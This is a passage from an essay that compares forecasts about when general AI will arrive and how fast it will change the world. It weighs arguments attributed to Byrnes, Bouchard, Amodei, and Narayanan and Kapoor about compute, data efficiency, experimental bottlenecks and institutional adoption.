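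A machine trained for two weeks would still need enough experience to learn from. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, and two weeks contain 336. To match that, the machine would need over 300 streams of experience at once, or experience that a computer can deliver faster than real time, such as text and simulations.

The learner would also need enough computing power. Suppose a gaming GPU performs 10^14 FLOPs a second. At Carlsmith's low estimate for the brain, 10^13, the GPU would take more than a year to do as much computing as a brain does in 18 years of waking life. At his middle estimate, 10^15, it would take 120 years. Finishing in two weeks would take about 30 such GPUs in the first case and 3,000 in the second. One GPU could finish in that time only if the algorithm needed far less computing than a brain for each hour of experience. Byrnes expects the training to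 be easy to split up, so he may have more than one GPU in mind for the two-week version.

Byrnes says language models will never be able to found a company and build it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. If they did, it would count heavily against his view. He also predicted that they would remain research tools, like a search engine or a programming library, rather than become independent researchers. The new 3-SAT algorithms that AI systems found in October 2026 already weaken that prediction.

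Bouchard also thinks something fundamental is missing, but infers that general intelligence is a long way off. Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and later put the chance by the end of 2034 at under 1 in 5,000. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires quick learning, so a large collection of slowly learned skills doesn't qualify.

Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar. A person who played StarCraft II for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice. Bouchard says AlphaStar had 60,000 years of self-play, over 2,500 times as much. The estimate of 13,300 years for its league would reduce the ratio to about 570. That is still a large gap, and it would be larger for any real player. Some leading players suspect that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because opponents who met it repeatedly learned how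 to beat it, while it couldn't adapt to them.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard's companion essay, lists six problems that researchers must solve, including data efficiency, continual learning and learning from video. A program that learned an unfamiliar, changing job from about as much experience as a person needs would therefore be strong evidence against the forecast.

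Bouchard's 2025 essay supported its argument with the claim that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field. That claim no longer holds. In 2026, AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a flurry of news about dozens of theorems that AI had proved. This is evidence that models can go beyond what people have written. It is weaker evidence that they can learn from little data, because mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for real-world results.

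Byrnes saw no contradiction between his view and Bouchard's. Both believe that today's algorithms lack something important, but they disagree about how soon someone will find it. Measuring the gap can't settle that, because we would still not know how hard the missing idea is to discover.

The LessWrong essay rejects their shared premise and predicts that familiar methods will close most of the gap, including world models, replay, synthetic data, larger networks and better continual learning. Most of these methods save data by using more computing, so the author thinks training a general intelligence would take at least 1,000 times as much computing as the best gaming GPU can supply.

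Two findings would count against this forecast. If developers combined all these methods at large scale and their models still needed hundreds of times as much data as people to learn a new job, the methods would probably lack something important. If somebody trained a humanlike learner on one GPU, the forecast would be wrong about how much computing such a learner needs. The language-model experiments give the forecast limited support, since extra computing reduced the data needed by only a factor of five to ten.

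The disagreement matters for governments. If training takes enormous computing power, they can control it by watching large data centres. Byrnes thinks that once the new algorithm is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it.

### How fast can the rest of the world move?

Amodei imagines millions of copies of a very capable AI, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects them to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. That is roughly a tenfold gain, much less than one might expect from their speed and numbers.

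He thinks a shortage of ideas causes much of the delay in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that many of these could have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Faster thinkers might have realised this much earlier, without any new experiments.

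Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and researchers often have to learn from one experiment before they can design the next. If waiting for experiments takes up a tenth of a project, then even instant thinking can make the project at most ten times faster. Choosing better experiments, or running more at once, would raise that limit.

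Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on institutions. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes their view that transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades". After a model gains an ability, companies still have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology* (May 2026), they add that this delay gives little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first.

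They have since qualified part of their argument. In 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said that this part would hold even if AI began to improve itself. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) said that it holds unless there is a discontinuity, which self-improving AI could cause. Narayanan still denied that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

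In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's abilities do. They contrast this with the belief that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles away, and cite Amodei's compressed century as an example. That is unfair to Amodei, since the essay describing it lists the obstacles at length and argues that AI will gradually find ways around many of them. He appears to mean the same thing by powerful AI as before, since *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his earlier definition.

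Competition could shorten the institutional delay. Forethought expects that if AI research automates itself and progress accelerates sharply, AI will learn most work in competitive industries within about another year, because firms that refuse to adopt it will lose to firms that do. This forecast would look wrong if companies took years to change their procedures to use very capable models, and Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades would look wrong if large firms rebuilt their work around new models in about a year.

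If Reed is right that models can master most unfamiliar work only by doing it, slow adoption may also slow learning. A hospital that takes five years to let a model help with patients delays the model's first practice there by five years.
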